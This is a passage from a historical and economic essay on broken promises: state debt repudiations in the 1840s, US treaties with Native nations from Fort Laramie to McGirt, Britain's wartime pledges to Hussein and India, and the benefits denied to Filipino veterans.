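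Indiana had planned to use a property tax from the start. Under their agreements with Congress, the western states could not tax federal land until five years after a settler bought it. Settlers bought huge amounts of land in the mid-1830s, so Indiana borrowed expecting its tax base to grow soon. Taxable acreage nearly tripled between 1835 and 1842, but the average value of an acre fell from $8.23 in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Indiana raised its tax to 40 cents on every $100 of property, a very high rate for the time. It still collected only $393,000 in 1842, when interest on its canal and railway debt was about $500,000.

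Wallis and colleagues calculate that the same tax rate would have brought in $632,000 if land had stayed at $7.05 an acre and everyone had paid. About a tenth of the tax went uncollected in 1842, but even so Indiana would have raised about $568,000, enough to cover the interest. Indiana therefore looks like Philip II of Spain, who defaulted because he lacked cash and then settled with his bankers.

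Southern states borrowed to set up land banks. The state gave its bonds to the bank, which sold them to investors and lent the money to planters. The planters mortgaged their land and used the loans to buy more land and slaves. The bank was supposed to pay the bondholders out of its profits, so the state never expected to tax anyone for the debt. When land prices fell after 1839, planters stopped paying the banks, the banks failed, and the bondholders turned to the state for payment.

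Taxpayers had little sympathy for the people who had gained from the loans. In 1842 the 284 shareholders of the Real Estate Bank of Arkansas owed it $1.5 million, more than three times what all its other borrowers owed. Every state that repudiated debt had handed bonds to a bank that then failed it. Michigan, for example, had sold bonds on credit to a bank that collapsed before it finished paying, and the state repudiated $2.3 million of bonds for which it said it had received nothing. Indiana and Illinois had similar complaints about some of their bonds but chose to settle.

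Alabama shows that a failed bank did not have to lead to default. The state owed $15.4 million, all for banks, and many of its citizens called for repudiation. But it had pledged its own credit and taken a large part in running its bank. Early in 1842 it restored the direct taxes it had abolished six years before. With these taxes and the proceeds of closing the banks, it just managed to pay.

### Mississippi's reasons

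Mississippi issued state bonds to invest $2 million in the Planters' Bank in the early 1830s and $5 million in the Union Bank in 1838. Its constitution allowed the legislature to pledge the state's credit only by a law that two successive legislatures passed, with an election in between. The Union Bank bill met this condition by passing in January 1837 and again in February 1838. Ten days after the second vote, the legislature passed a supplement to the law, but the next legislature did not pass it again. The supplement required the governor to buy $5 million of the bank's shares with the proceeds of the bonds, and it prohibited selling the bonds below face value.

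That August the Union Bank sold the bonds to a Philadelphia bank, which was to pay in five instalments up to July 1839. Interest began accruing before the first instalment, and the bonds were payable in England at an outdated exchange rate. Wallis and colleagues calculate that the Union Bank had to repay $1,095 for every $1,000 it received. It lost heavily and failed to pay the interest in 1841. In February 1842 Mississippi repudiated the bonds, arguing that the supplement was unconstitutional and that the Union Bank had sold them for less than their face value.

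Mississippi allowed people to sue it in its own courts, and the constitutional argument failed there. In *State v. Johnson* (1853), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that the state had pledged its credit in the original act, which two legislatures had properly passed. The supplement gave the state a larger share of the bank's profits but did not add to its debt. The judges also found no proof of a sale below face value. The state still did not pay. In 1852 its voters had also repudiated the Planters' Bank bonds, which had nothing to do with the complaints about the 1838 supplement and sale. The argument may have persuaded some people, but it cannot explain the whole repudiation.

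Politics explains more of Mississippi's repudiation. Thomson's unpublished draft, *‘A Disposition to Seize and Divide’*, describes how Governor Alexander McNutt welcomed the sale of the Union Bank bonds and turned against it within months. By 1841 he was calling for repudiation, and that year voters elected a legislature that agreed with him. Democratic newspapers presented the debt as a contest between ordinary taxpayers and rich bankers. But Senator Robert Walker went to court to have the state honour the bonds. Jefferson Davis, who became a senator for Mississippi later in the decade, defended the repudiation in letters to *The Times* of London.

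McNutt argued that the state had no choice because its treasury was empty, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Alexander G. McNutt, Twelfth Governor of Mississippi*. Wallis and colleagues disagree, finding that the property tax alone brought in enough to cover the $250,000 annual interest on the Union Bank bonds. The state was presumably already spending that money on other things, so paying would have meant raising taxes or cutting spending. But Alabama had shown that a neighbouring state could bear this.

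Repudiation freed Mississippi from $7 million of debt. If it fared like most of the states that did not repay, it lost access to outside credit until the Civil War. The legislature never reversed its decision, and in 1890 a new constitution prohibited the state from ever redeeming the bonds.

### Little need for loans, or dislike of taxes?

Mississippi had less obvious use for new loans than Ohio, since it had borrowed only for banks and had no half-built canals to finish. It may have repudiated its debt because it no longer needed lenders. But a simple dislike of taxes would also explain the repudiation, and the two motives are hard to separate. In the basic condition, a state's gain from breaking the promise is the taxes it avoids, and its loss is the future loans it gives up. A refusal to pay shows only that the legislators cared more about avoiding the taxes than about keeping access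 to loans. The lack of new borrowing afterwards does not settle the matter either, because a state that wants no loans and a state that cannot get any both end up with no new debt.

Alabama is the best available comparison with Mississippi. It too had borrowed only for banks, yet it paid, which suggests that having little need for future loans is not enough to explain Mississippi's default. A more likely explanation is that Alabama's government had run its bank and accepted the debt as its own, while Mississippi's voters could see their state's debt as that of bankers and planters.

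The bondholders' influence complicates the comparison with Pennsylvania. Foreigners held much of Mississippi's debt and most of Pennsylvania's, but Pennsylvanians had also bought their own state's bonds, and some of them could vote. In 1843 Barings and five other banks put up £2,500 for a campaign to make defaulting states pay. Thomson reports that their agent in Pennsylvania paid newspapers to print articles, collected petitions from local bondholders and discussed buying influence over legislators. He also drafted a tax bill, and in April 1844 the legislature passed a version with a higher rate than he had proposed. Thomson credits the campaign with getting Pennsylvania to resume payment. Similar efforts failed in Mississippi, so such pressure probably helped only where many voters were already willing to pay.

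English's account fits Ohio well, and it may explain why Indiana and Illinois settled with their creditors even though Michigan had shown that they could repudiate part of their debt. The evidence is too thin to tell whether the states that never paid held out because they had little need to borrow again or because they strongly disliked taxes. Beach (2017), in *Do Markets Reward Constitutional Reform?*, could not find consistent yearly figures on state borrowing after 1842. The closest source, a later census report, gives each state's debt for 1853 and 1860 but not for the years between.

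### What later research adds

Between 1842 and 1860, twenty states put limits on government borrowing into their constitutions. Many had to win voters' approval for new debt or pass a new tax with it. Beach compared the prices of these states' bonds before and after the reforms with the prices of other states' bonds at the same time. Bonds of states that had defaulted rose 12 percent in a simple comparison and 4 percent once he allowed for each state's existing trend. Bonds of states that had never defaulted fell 1 to 4 percent, perhaps because investors took the reform as a sign of hidden trouble. Mississippi, Arkansas and Florida adopted no such limits.

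Former defaulters' bonds became more valuable after the states limited their borrowing. If investors had trusted these states only because the states wanted to borrow again, the limits should have made the old bonds look less safe. Investors evidently cared more about the promise of taxes and a smaller total debt, which fits the account of Wallis and colleagues better than English's. *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* similarly credits the new limits with helping many defaulters return to the market quickly and on good terms.

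Weidenmier compares two groups of lenders to the same borrower, a comparison the state debts do not provide. In 1861 Davis became president of the Confederacy, the slave states that had left the Union. An agent of the United States government reminded European investors of his views on repudiation, and the Rothschilds and Barings refused to sell Confederate bonds. The Confederacy also fell behind on its payments to British arms suppliers, who cut off its credit in November 1862. To settle these debts, it issued £3 million of bonds in March 1863, mostly in England. Holders could exchange the bonds for cotton. The Confederacy kept paying interest on them until March 1865, a few weeks before its capital fell.

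The Confederacy also sold bonds in Amsterdam, where it bought few weapons, and never paid any interest on them. The bonds raised only £2,500. At the opening price of half their face value, the interest would have been about £400 a year, so a lack of money does not explain the default. The Confederacy needed the British suppliers and had little use for the Dutch investors, but officials may also not have bothered with so small a sum. The English bonds show what the Confederate government itself chose to do only in the last year of the war, because the bank that issued them had set aside part of the proceeds for the first two interest payments.

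## Losing the power to help and the power to harm: United States treaties with Native nations

The bondholders whom Mississippi refused to pay could withhold new loans, but they had no way to hurt the state. Native nations in North America were once useful as allies and trading partners, and dangerous as enemies. Over about a century they lost both kinds of leverage, while the United States broke one promise to them after another.

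### Allies whom nobody could easily defeat

The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815, where for a long time neither Europeans nor Native peoples could get what they wanted by force. French governors needed furs and warriors to fight the British, so they gave presents, mediated quarrels and often accepted Native customs for settling a killing. The English had similar reasons for staying on good terms. The fur trade was profitable and war was costly, according to an article from the Independent Institute, a free-market research organisation. The Iroquois still had great power in colonial treaty talks, according to a review of a book by Colin Calloway in the history magazine Commonplace.

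The United States began with a weak army and the same neighbours. When its citizens settled on land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, the government feared a war. *Governing the United States and tribal rights* recounts that General Josiah Harmar's soldiers evicted some of the settlers, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Iroquois, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations. In 1791 warriors from the Ohio country and the Great Lakes killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. The Native nations' power to harm the United States gave the government a reason to restrain its own citizens, although it did not always have the means to do so.

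The War of 1812, which lasted until early 1815, ended the competition between empires that had made these nations valuable. Many of them fought on Britain's side. In the peace talks at Ghent, Britain first demanded a protected Native territory south of the Great Lakes, then settled for a clause restoring the tribes to their position of 1811. It never enforced the clause. Spain gave up Florida a few years later. Native nations could no longer threaten to join a rival empire and had lost their best source of guns, so they became both less useful and less dangerous to the United States.

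The population of the United States grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 9.6 million in 1820. Most of the newcomers to the frontier were farmers, who needed the land but, unlike fur traders, did not need the hunters who lived on it. An article on Plains treaties from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln calls what followed "a buyer's market", in which poor nations under pressure from settlers could rarely refuse to sell. Federal law weakened their position further by allowing them to sell only to the federal government.

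### How the terms worsened

In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaty terms changed. He digitised almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used software to compare their wording. They differed mainly on a single scale of harshness, based on the land and resources that a nation had to give up. Spirling then tracked the average harshness of the treaties over time.

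Historians had long treated 1871 as the turning point because Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations that year. Spirling found little change then. He explains in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary for the journal's website, that the terms had already turned harsher in the 1820s. He concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming economic and military power.

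The date fits the loss of leverage after the War of 1812. But cotton planting was spreading across the South in the same years, making Native land there more valuable to settlers, and the timing alone cannot separate the two causes. Spirling's scale also measures what the United States demanded in each new treaty, not whether it kept the old ones. But the two are closely related, because a new treaty often took land that an earlier one had guaranteed. A nation that signed away part of its territory to keep the rest was in much the same position as a lender who lowers his interest rate so that the borrower still has a reason to pay him.

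Scott Wood's 1992 Montana State University thesis, *The elasticity of force*, describes how the government mostly bought land early in the nineteenth century and later took it by force. Wood tested a theory of bargaining under threat on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less. Even so, the United States had paid some $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's article.

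### Buying land or fighting for it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) offers an explanation for why the government stopped buying land when it could buy so cheaply. It treats the frontier as a dispute that two parties can settle by negotiation or by force. According to the summary in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the choice depends on the relative costs, so violence becomes more likely when fighting is cheaper.

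As an invented example, suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe living on it. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. The settlers can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. The tribe can expect 30 − 20 = 10, so it would accept anything above 10. Both sides therefore gain from a sale at any price between 10 and 70. What each side can expect if bargaining fails, here 30 for the settlers and 10 for the tribe, is called its disagreement point.

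If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 percent, and their own cost of fighting falls to 5 because other taxpayers pay for the soldiers, they can expect to gain 85 from a war. They will therefore pay at most 15 for the land. The tribe can expect to lose 14 by fighting, so it does better to leave for nothing. The settlers' greater strength lets them get the land for almost nothing, but both sides still do better with a sale than with a war.

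Fighting therefore needs a further cause, and two seem possible from these numbers. One is the trouble of arranging a sale, with its commissions, councils and signatures. The settlers now prefer to fight if this costs them more than 15. Before, at the tribe's lowest price, it would have had to cost them more than 60. The other is a disagreement about who would win. Suppose gold raises the land's value to 300 for both sides. The settlers will now pay up to 35, but a tribe that won the last war and still thinks its chances are even will want at least 130.

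According to an Independent Institute review of a later book by Anderson, he believes Indian wars became more frequent after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight. Soldiers and officers gained from campaigns that taxpayers funded. The causation may also run the other way, since a government that expected to fight for the West had reason to keep an army there.

Other economists object to the sharp line between raiding and trading. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) describes relations that avoided open war as often still structurally violent. The model is partly consistent with this objection, since the tribe in the second example leaves without a battle only because it would lose one.

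### The Fort Laramie treaty

In 1866 and 1867 the Sioux, led by Red Cloud, fought the army over a road to the Montana goldfields that crossed their hunting grounds. They fought well enough to win most of what they wanted. One early historian called the resulting treaty the only case in which the United States had gone to war and then conceded everything the enemy demanded. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes him in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), which recounts this history.

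The treaty of 29 April 1868 created the Great Sioux Reservation, which covered about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The United States promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of it and agreed to keep unauthorised people out. It also promised rations for four years, schools, farming equipment and yearly supplies of clothing. The Sioux could keep hunting on certain lands outside the reservation as long as there were enough buffalo. In return, they gave up their other territory, agreed not to attack settlers and dropped their opposition to railways outside the reservation. To protect them later on, Article 12 made any sale of reservation land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

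In the summer of 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led nearly 1,000 soldiers and teamsters into the Black Hills and confirmed that they contained gold. Newspapers reported the discovery, and prospectors followed. General Philip Sheridan ordered the army to keep them out, but he also let it be known that he would support settlement if Congress ended the treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission tried and failed to buy or rent the hills. That November President Ulysses Grant decided that the army should stop resisting the miners. Sheridan passed on the order with instructions to carry it out quietly and keep it confidential.

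In December 1875 the government told Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January or be treated as hostile. Winter made this impossible. The army attacked, and on 25 June 1876 the Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. But the army soon forced many of them to surrender and took their guns and horses, which left them dependent on government food.

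The treaty's four years of rations ended in 1872, but Congress kept paying for food. In August 1876 it barred further funding unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A second commission brought a finished agreement and presented it only to chiefs and leading men. About 10 percent of the adult men signed, far below the three-quarters the treaty required. Congress enacted the terms anyway in February 1877 and took more than 7 million acres. The Sioux were to get rations until they could support themselves.

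The Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills without Congress's permission, which they obtained in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again before a new claims tribunal, and lost again in 1975 because the earlier judgment barred the claim. The court that ruled against them in 1975 still said that American history would probably never offer a more "ripe and rank" case of dishonourable dealing. Congress lifted that bar in 1978. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld an award of the land's 1877 value with interest at 5 percent a year. The government pointed to at least $43 million it had spent on rations, but the Court found that Congress had never intended them as a fair price for the hills.

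| The price of the Black Hills | Amount |
|---|---|
| Least the Sioux would accept in 1875 | $70 million |
| The commission's offer in 1875 | $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent |
| Value in 1877, as the claims tribunal later found | $17.1 million |
| That value with simple interest to 1980 | about $105 million |

The Sioux have refused the money. Teaching American History's introduction to *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion.

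### Laws in place of treaties

By the time Congress took the Black Hills, it had ended treaty-making with Native nations. An 1871 law declared that the United States would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent power with which it could make treaties. The law also gave the House of Representatives a say in dealings that the president and the Senate had handled alone. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified. Officials continued to negotiate agreements, which Congress then passed as ordinary laws.

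The old treaties were easy to override. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had signed one at Medicine Lodge in 1867 with the same three-quarters rule as the Sioux treaty. In 1900 Congress opened their reservation to settlers under an agreement that too few men had signed. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to examine whether officials had used fraud or collected enough signatures, holding that Congress could override an Indian treaty by passing a law. The Court accepted that Congress had "a moral obligation" to act in good faith, but presumed that it had done so and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress.

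Under the law of 1900, the three tribes received at least 320 acres for each head of family, 480,000 acres of shared grazing and $2 million for the rest of their land. Even so, Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*.

In its 1980 judgment on the Black Hills, the Supreme Court said that when a tribe claims compensation, judges should no longer presume that Congress acted in good faith and must look at what it did. The ruling made breaking a treaty more expensive, but Congress could still do it.

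### Need, greed, contempt and settlers

The Sioux and the Kiowa had similar treaties with the United States. The last Kiowa and Comanche fighters surrendered in 1875. For the next 25 years, these nations could do little to harm or help the United States, yet Congress left their reservation largely whole until settlers pressed for its farmland. By contrast, the Sioux were still strong enough to defeat Custer when Grant stopped protecting the Black Hills. In both cases, the value of the land explains the timing of the breach better than declining leverage does. A government can keep a promise for decades after the other side loses its leverage if nobody gains much by breaking it.

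But leverage affected what the United States could take and what it paid. In 1868 the government gave up a road to a goldfield because the Sioux had made the road too hard to hold. In 1875, while the Sioux were still armed, it offered $6 million for the Black Hills. In the autumn of 1876 it got them from people who had just lost their guns and horses, in exchange for a promise of food.

Racial contempt also played a part. EBSCO, a reference publisher, quotes the *Lone Wolf* opinion's description of Native Americans as an "ignorant and dependent race". Such contempt helps to explain why judges could treat a treaty partner as a ward, and why they assumed that the government, as guardian, meant well. It does not easily explain why terms worsened in the 1820s, because it was already present in the 1780s, when settlers often did not regard killing Indians as a crime and the government was anxious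 to avoid war with them.

The Court in *Lone Wolf* said that Congress could override treaties with foreign countries in the same way. A foreign country can usually retaliate, which would suggest that Native nations lost more because they had less leverage. But the precedent the Court cited concerned an 1888 law that shut out Chinese workers in breach of a treaty with China. China was weak at the time and hostility to Chinese people was intense, so the precedent fits an explanation based on race as well as one based on power.

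The government also did not fully control its own citizens. Harmar's failure in the 1780s shows that settlers could ruin a promise even when officials had good reason to keep it. By 1875 the government's inability to restrain settlers was less of the problem. Grant believed that resisting the miners only made them keener, and his commanders had said publicly that they hoped to see the hills opened. A government will try harder to hold back its own voters if the alternative is a war it might lose, so pressure from settlers had more influence as Native military power declined.

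### A promise revived

In the 1830s the United States drove the Muscogee (Creek) Nation out of Alabama and Georgia and promised it a new homeland in what became Oklahoma. Congress later broke up most of the nation's common land into private plots, and for about a century Oklahoma prosecuted Native people there as if the reservation no longer existed. The state convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of serious crimes. He argued that only a federal court could try him because the crimes took place on the Muscogee reservation.

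In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation still existed. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the majority relied on the words of the treaties and statutes. Only Congress could end the reservation, and no law had done so. Courts later applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole nations. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, put the land at stake at about 19 million acres, the eastern half of Oklahoma.

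The ruling changed who could prosecute crimes, and the tribes' own courts took on much of the work. The Choctaw courts' caseload, for example, grew by 1,000% (KGOU, *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%*, 2026). But in 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the state to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations, which many lawyers had thought only the federal government could do.

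Oklahoma has fought hardest to keep *McGirt* from applying to taxes. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives on the reservation and works for her nation, claimed exemption from state income tax under a U.S. Supreme Court precedent from the 1970s. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against her in 2025, holding that *McGirt* covered only criminal law. The state's tax commission urged the U.S. Supreme Court to reject her appeal or else "revisit" *McGirt*, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma asks SCOTUS to ignore Muscogee citizen tax dispute or 'revisit McGirt'* (2025). The Court declined the case on 6 April 2026. As a result, according to NonDoc's *SCOTUS Stroble petition denied* (2026), eastern Oklahoma is a set of reservations for criminal law but mostly not for civil law.

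In Bloomberg Government's *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact* (2026), the law professor Pippa Browde thinks the state court misread the precedent. She estimates that the decision affects about 200,000 people and $73 million a year in tax. The decision also makes it impractical for the Muscogee Nation to levy its own income tax, since its citizens would have to pay twice.

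A federal appeals court was due to hear two cases on 17 November 2026, one on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and the other on the Muscogee Nation's authority over members of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). Oklahoma is paying $500,000 towards Tulsa's side of the Muscogee case, according to Pablo's *Oklahoma lawmakers give district attorneys $500K for Tulsa, Muscogee Nation jurisdiction fight* (2026).

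The Muscogee had no army or foreign ally when *McGirt* upheld their reservation in 2020, so written terms can clearly matter long after leverage has gone. Spirling's conclusion about institutions holds for the bargains he measured, but not for all their later effects. The treaties worked because the United States had courts that sometimes ruled against it, and they worked best where it had least to lose. *McGirt* changed jurisdiction over criminal cases without returning any private land, and the Oklahoma courts declined to extend the ruling when tax revenue was at stake. Congress could still abolish the Muscogee reservation by passing a law. The Sioux won a larger sum than the government had ever offered them, but no court has given them back the Black Hills.

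## Promises made for one task: wartime pledges after victory

Native nations lost their leverage over about a century, but a wartime ally can lose it on the day the enemy surrenders. In a one-task promise, the stronger party needs the weaker one for a single job and owes the reward only after the job is done. The better the weaker party fights, the sooner its partner can do without it. When the reward falls due, the future value of the relationship, *v* in the basic condition, is zero. However patient it is, a government that owes a reward of 100 saves 100 by withholding it and loses nothing it still wants from the other side, so if it pays, it must have some other reason.

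### The Arab revolt

In July 1915, when Britain was at war with the Ottoman Empire, Hussein, the Sharif of Mecca, wrote to Sir Henry McMahon, the British high commissioner in Egypt, and offered to lead an Arab revolt. *The McMahon-Hussein correspondence, 1915-16* (Indiana University Press) prints their ten letters. Hussein wanted Britain to recognise an independent Arab state from what is now southern Turkey to the Indian Ocean, and from the Mediterranean to Persia. McMahon first replied that it was too early to discuss boundaries. Hussein complained of his "coldness and hesitation", and on 24 October McMahon gave the pledge.

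He wrote that Britain was "prepared to recognize and support the independence of the Arabs" within the boundaries Hussein had proposed, but he excluded two districts on the northern coast and the parts of Syria west of "the districts of Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo". Baghdad and Basra would need "special administrative arrangements". His assurances applied only where Britain could act without harming the interests of its ally France.

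Hussein saw the danger of helping Britain before it had met his claims. In November he wrote that the Allies might make peace and leave the Arabs to face Turkey alone, or settle the Arabs' future without regard to their claims. McMahon promised that Britain would make no peace that failed to free the Arabs from German and Turkish domination, but this did not rule out British or French domination. Hussein postponed his claim to Beirut until after the war, and McMahon postponed the question of Baghdad until the enemy's defeat, so both would come up when Britain least needed Hussein's help. McMahon even told him that victory would further strengthen the friendship between Britain and France.

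Hussein got better terms on supplies. McMahon sent him £20,000 in December as a sign of good faith. In February Hussein asked for £50,000 in gold to pay his troops and cover other costs, along with 5,000 rifles and 38,000 sacks of rice, flour and barley. Britain sent the gold at once and agreed to hold the rest at Port Sudan, across the Red Sea, until the revolt began. The revolt began in June 1916. Arab forces raided the railway to Medina, tied down Ottoman garrisons and entered Damascus with the British in October 1918.

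Meanwhile, Britain and France had secretly agreed in May 1916 how to divide the region. Under the terms in Boston University's *The Sykes-Picot Agreement*, France could rule the Syrian coast as it saw fit, and Britain southern Mesopotamia, including Baghdad. Palestine would have an international administration. In the lands between, both powers would recognise and protect an independent Arab state, with French advisers in the north and British ones in the south. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, accepted on condition that the Arabs cooperated and took Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo. An editorial note in Vassar College's *Sykes-Picot Agreement, May 1916* suggests that two of the articles were meant to allow for the pledge to Hussein.

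The settlement after the war was harder to reconcile with the letters than the secret agreement was, though the agreement is often treated as the betrayal itself. In 1920 the Allies assigned Syria to France, and in July a French army drove Hussein's son Faisal out of Damascus, which both the letters and the agreement had placed in the Arab state. Tell (2017) adds in *Sykes-Picot Agreement* that the peace conferences also gave Britain Palestine and Mosul. British troops had occupied Syria until late 1919, when the government withdrew them and left Faisal to deal with France. Britain still needed France in Europe but no longer had an Ottoman army to fight. The withdrawal also saved money while Britain was demobilising, so the end of its need for Arab help is only part of the explanation.

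### Was the Arab pledge clear enough to break?

The argument over Palestine is harder to settle. British and Arab representatives reviewed the letters together in 1939, and the Colonial Office's *Report of a Committee Set Up to Consider Certain Correspondence* (1939) sets out both cases. Palestine lay inside the area Hussein had claimed, as the British side accepted, so it was part of the pledge unless McMahon had excluded it.

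The British representatives argued that Palestine lay to the west of the four "districts". This works only if the district of Damascus means the whole Ottoman province of Syria, which ran south to the Gulf of Aqaba. The Arab representatives took "district" to mean the country around each town, so that McMahon had excluded only the coast of northern Syria. Their reading is more natural. Homs and Hama were towns in the same province as Damascus, so McMahon would have had no reason to list them separately if he meant provinces.

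Britain's other argument was stronger. McMahon had reserved French interests without defining the area they covered, and in October 1915 France claimed Palestine as part of Syria. The Arab side answered that France had since dropped its claim, so any reason to exclude Palestine had gone. The British denied that France had dropped the claim and said the reservation would have stood anyway.

Each side could also cite an official involved in the pledge on what Britain had intended. McMahon wrote in 1937 that he had not meant to include Palestine. Grey, who had instructed him to give the pledge, had told the House of Lords in 1923 that he seriously doubted the government's reading. The committee reached no agreement, but the British members conceded that the wording was "not so specific and unmistakable" as people had thought when McMahon wrote it.

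Britain made Hussein's son Faisal king of Iraq in 1921, after a costly revolt there, and made Faisal's brother Abdullah ruler of Transjordan. Stein (2010) points out that Transjordan made up 80 percent of the disputed area. But neither the people west of the Jordan nor those in Damascus got the independence they thought Britain had promised.

### A pledge with no date: India

Britain also drew heavily on India. *Dismantling Rights* (Quisumbing King, 2023), a study of colonial soldiers, cites an estimate that more than 500,000 Indian soldiers served in France, the Middle East and Africa during the First World War. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the minister responsible for India, told Parliament that British policy was "the progressive realisation of responsible government in India", within the empire. He added that progress would come in stages and that the British and Indian governments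 would judge the timing and size of each one, which made the promise hard to break.

In March 1919, four months after the fighting ended, the government of India passed the Rowlatt Act, although the elected Indian members of its legislature opposed it. The Act let officials detain suspects without trial and try political cases without juries, much as they had under wartime emergency powers. The government argued that revolutionary conspiracies would outlast the war. Protests followed, and on 13 April troops fired on a crowd in Amritsar, killing 379 people by the official count.

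That December the British Parliament passed the first instalment of self-government. Provincial ministers who answered to elected councils took over matters such as education and health, while British governors kept control of the police and finance. Montagu's declaration had therefore led to some self-government, though far less than many Indians expected after their part in the war. The Rowlatt Act withheld the return to ordinary law in peacetime. The case is weak evidence that Britain dropped a promise because it no longer needed the other side. Britain made its main concession after the soldiers had fought, and it still relied largely on Indian soldiers, officials and taxpayers to rule India.

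### Filipino soldiers under American command

The Philippines was an American colony in 1941, and a 1934 law had set it on a path to independence. On 26 July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt called its army into the service of the United States. Quisumbing King counts about 120,000 men in that army, and another 70,000 guerrillas and later recruits. They fought the Japanese invasion and then the occupation.

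American officials repeatedly treated Filipino soldiers as American soldiers. According to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, the Veterans Administration, which ran soldiers' benefits, approved a legal opinion in May 1942 that they were in "active service". General Douglas MacArthur promised them equal pay by radio that year. In September 1945 the agency still held that they qualified for the same benefits as Americans, including those under the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans money for education, training and housing. But Moore (2023) points out in *Soldiers of a forgotten empire* that Congress had neither authorised MacArthur to equalise pay nor approved the agency's ruling.

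On 27 August 1945, twelve days after Japan's surrender, Senator Carl Hayden asked the Veterans Administration what benefits for Filipino soldiers would cost. Its head, General Omar Bradley, estimated $3 billion over 75 years, compared with about $200 billion for all American veterans. In February 1946 Congress gave the Philippine army $200 million but attached a clause, the first of two Rescission Acts, under which the soldiers' wartime service did not count as "active military, naval, or air service" for benefits purposes. They kept compensation for disability or death, at half the American rate, and any life insurance they already had.

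Hayden argued that the Philippines needed roads, ports and jobs more than monthly payments to veterans. Other officials pointed to the lower cost of living and the difficulty of running American programmes there. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Filipino Veterans' Benefits* (2009) quotes a blunter reason from the hearings on the second Act, which dealt with men who had enlisted from October 1945: wartime benefits should not apply to them "because hostilities have actually ceased". That reason was harder to defend for veterans who had fought in the war.

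President Harry Truman signed the first Act under protest. He said in a statement that the United States still had a "moral obligation" to men who had fought as American nationals under the American flag (Truman Library, 1946). The Act cut benefits deeply but left some pensions, which would eventually cost half a billion pesos, or about $250 million, according to an April statement (Truman Library, 1946). That is roughly a twelfth of Bradley's figure for full benefits, if the two estimates are comparable.

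The veterans' benefits later increased when the United States needed the Philippines again. In 1966 Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, agreed to send 2,000 engineers and security troops to the war in Vietnam. Many of the veterans supported him, and he wanted gains he could show them. The American government adjusted disabled veterans' pensions to offset the peso's fall in value and extended hospital care, but it refused to reconsider the GI Bill. Moore attributes these gains mainly to the Cold War. After the Vietnam War, senators complained that Filipino veterans received too much, and in 1981 Congress declared that their medical care was primarily the Philippines' responsibility.

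### Votes, citizenship and the GI Bill

American veterans of the same war kept the GI Bill. After August 1945 the United States needed neither them nor the Filipino veterans to fight Japan, so the end of the task cannot by itself explain why Congress treated the two groups differently. An obvious difference is that the Americans could vote for Congress and the Filipinos could not. The Americans also numbered about 16 million and had powerful organisations to speak for them, while the Filipinos were about 1.4 percent of those who served.

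Two smaller groups complicate this explanation. About 80,000 Puerto Ricans served, and people living in Puerto Rico could not vote for president or voting members of Congress. Yet Quisumbing King found that Bradley, who suggested making the Philippine government responsible for Filipino veterans, suggested nothing similar for Puerto Ricans. Congress also let the "Old Scouts", some 12,000 Filipinos in a unit that had always belonged to the regular United States Army, keep full benefits. Neither group had the vote, but Puerto Ricans were citizens of a territory that the United States meant to keep, and nobody could plausibly call the Old Scouts a foreign army. Their small numbers also kept the cost of their benefits low.

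Quisumbing King argues that the approach of Philippine independence let Congress recast what it owed the other Filipinos as foreign aid. She also sees a continuation of older racial exclusions. The treatment of the Old Scouts shows that race alone did not decide who was eligible, but race may have made the broken promise easier to accept. Black American veterans had the same rights as white ones under the GI Bill, but local officials often kept them from using those rights, especially in the South, where most Black people could not vote. Even where formal membership could protect a veteran's entitlement on paper, whether he received the money depended partly on political power.

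Some of the Filipino veterans eventually gained the vote. A 1990 law let them become American citizens if they settled in the United States. By 1998 nearly 40 percent of the 70,000 eligible veterans had done so, many of them in California and Hawaii, and members of Congress from those states took up their cause. In 2009 Congress gave each surviving veteran a single payment, $15,000 for citizens and $9,000 for others. Moore credits the payments to the growing political power of Filipino Americans. But most of the veterans had died by then, which made the payments much cheaper, and even those who could not vote received a payment.

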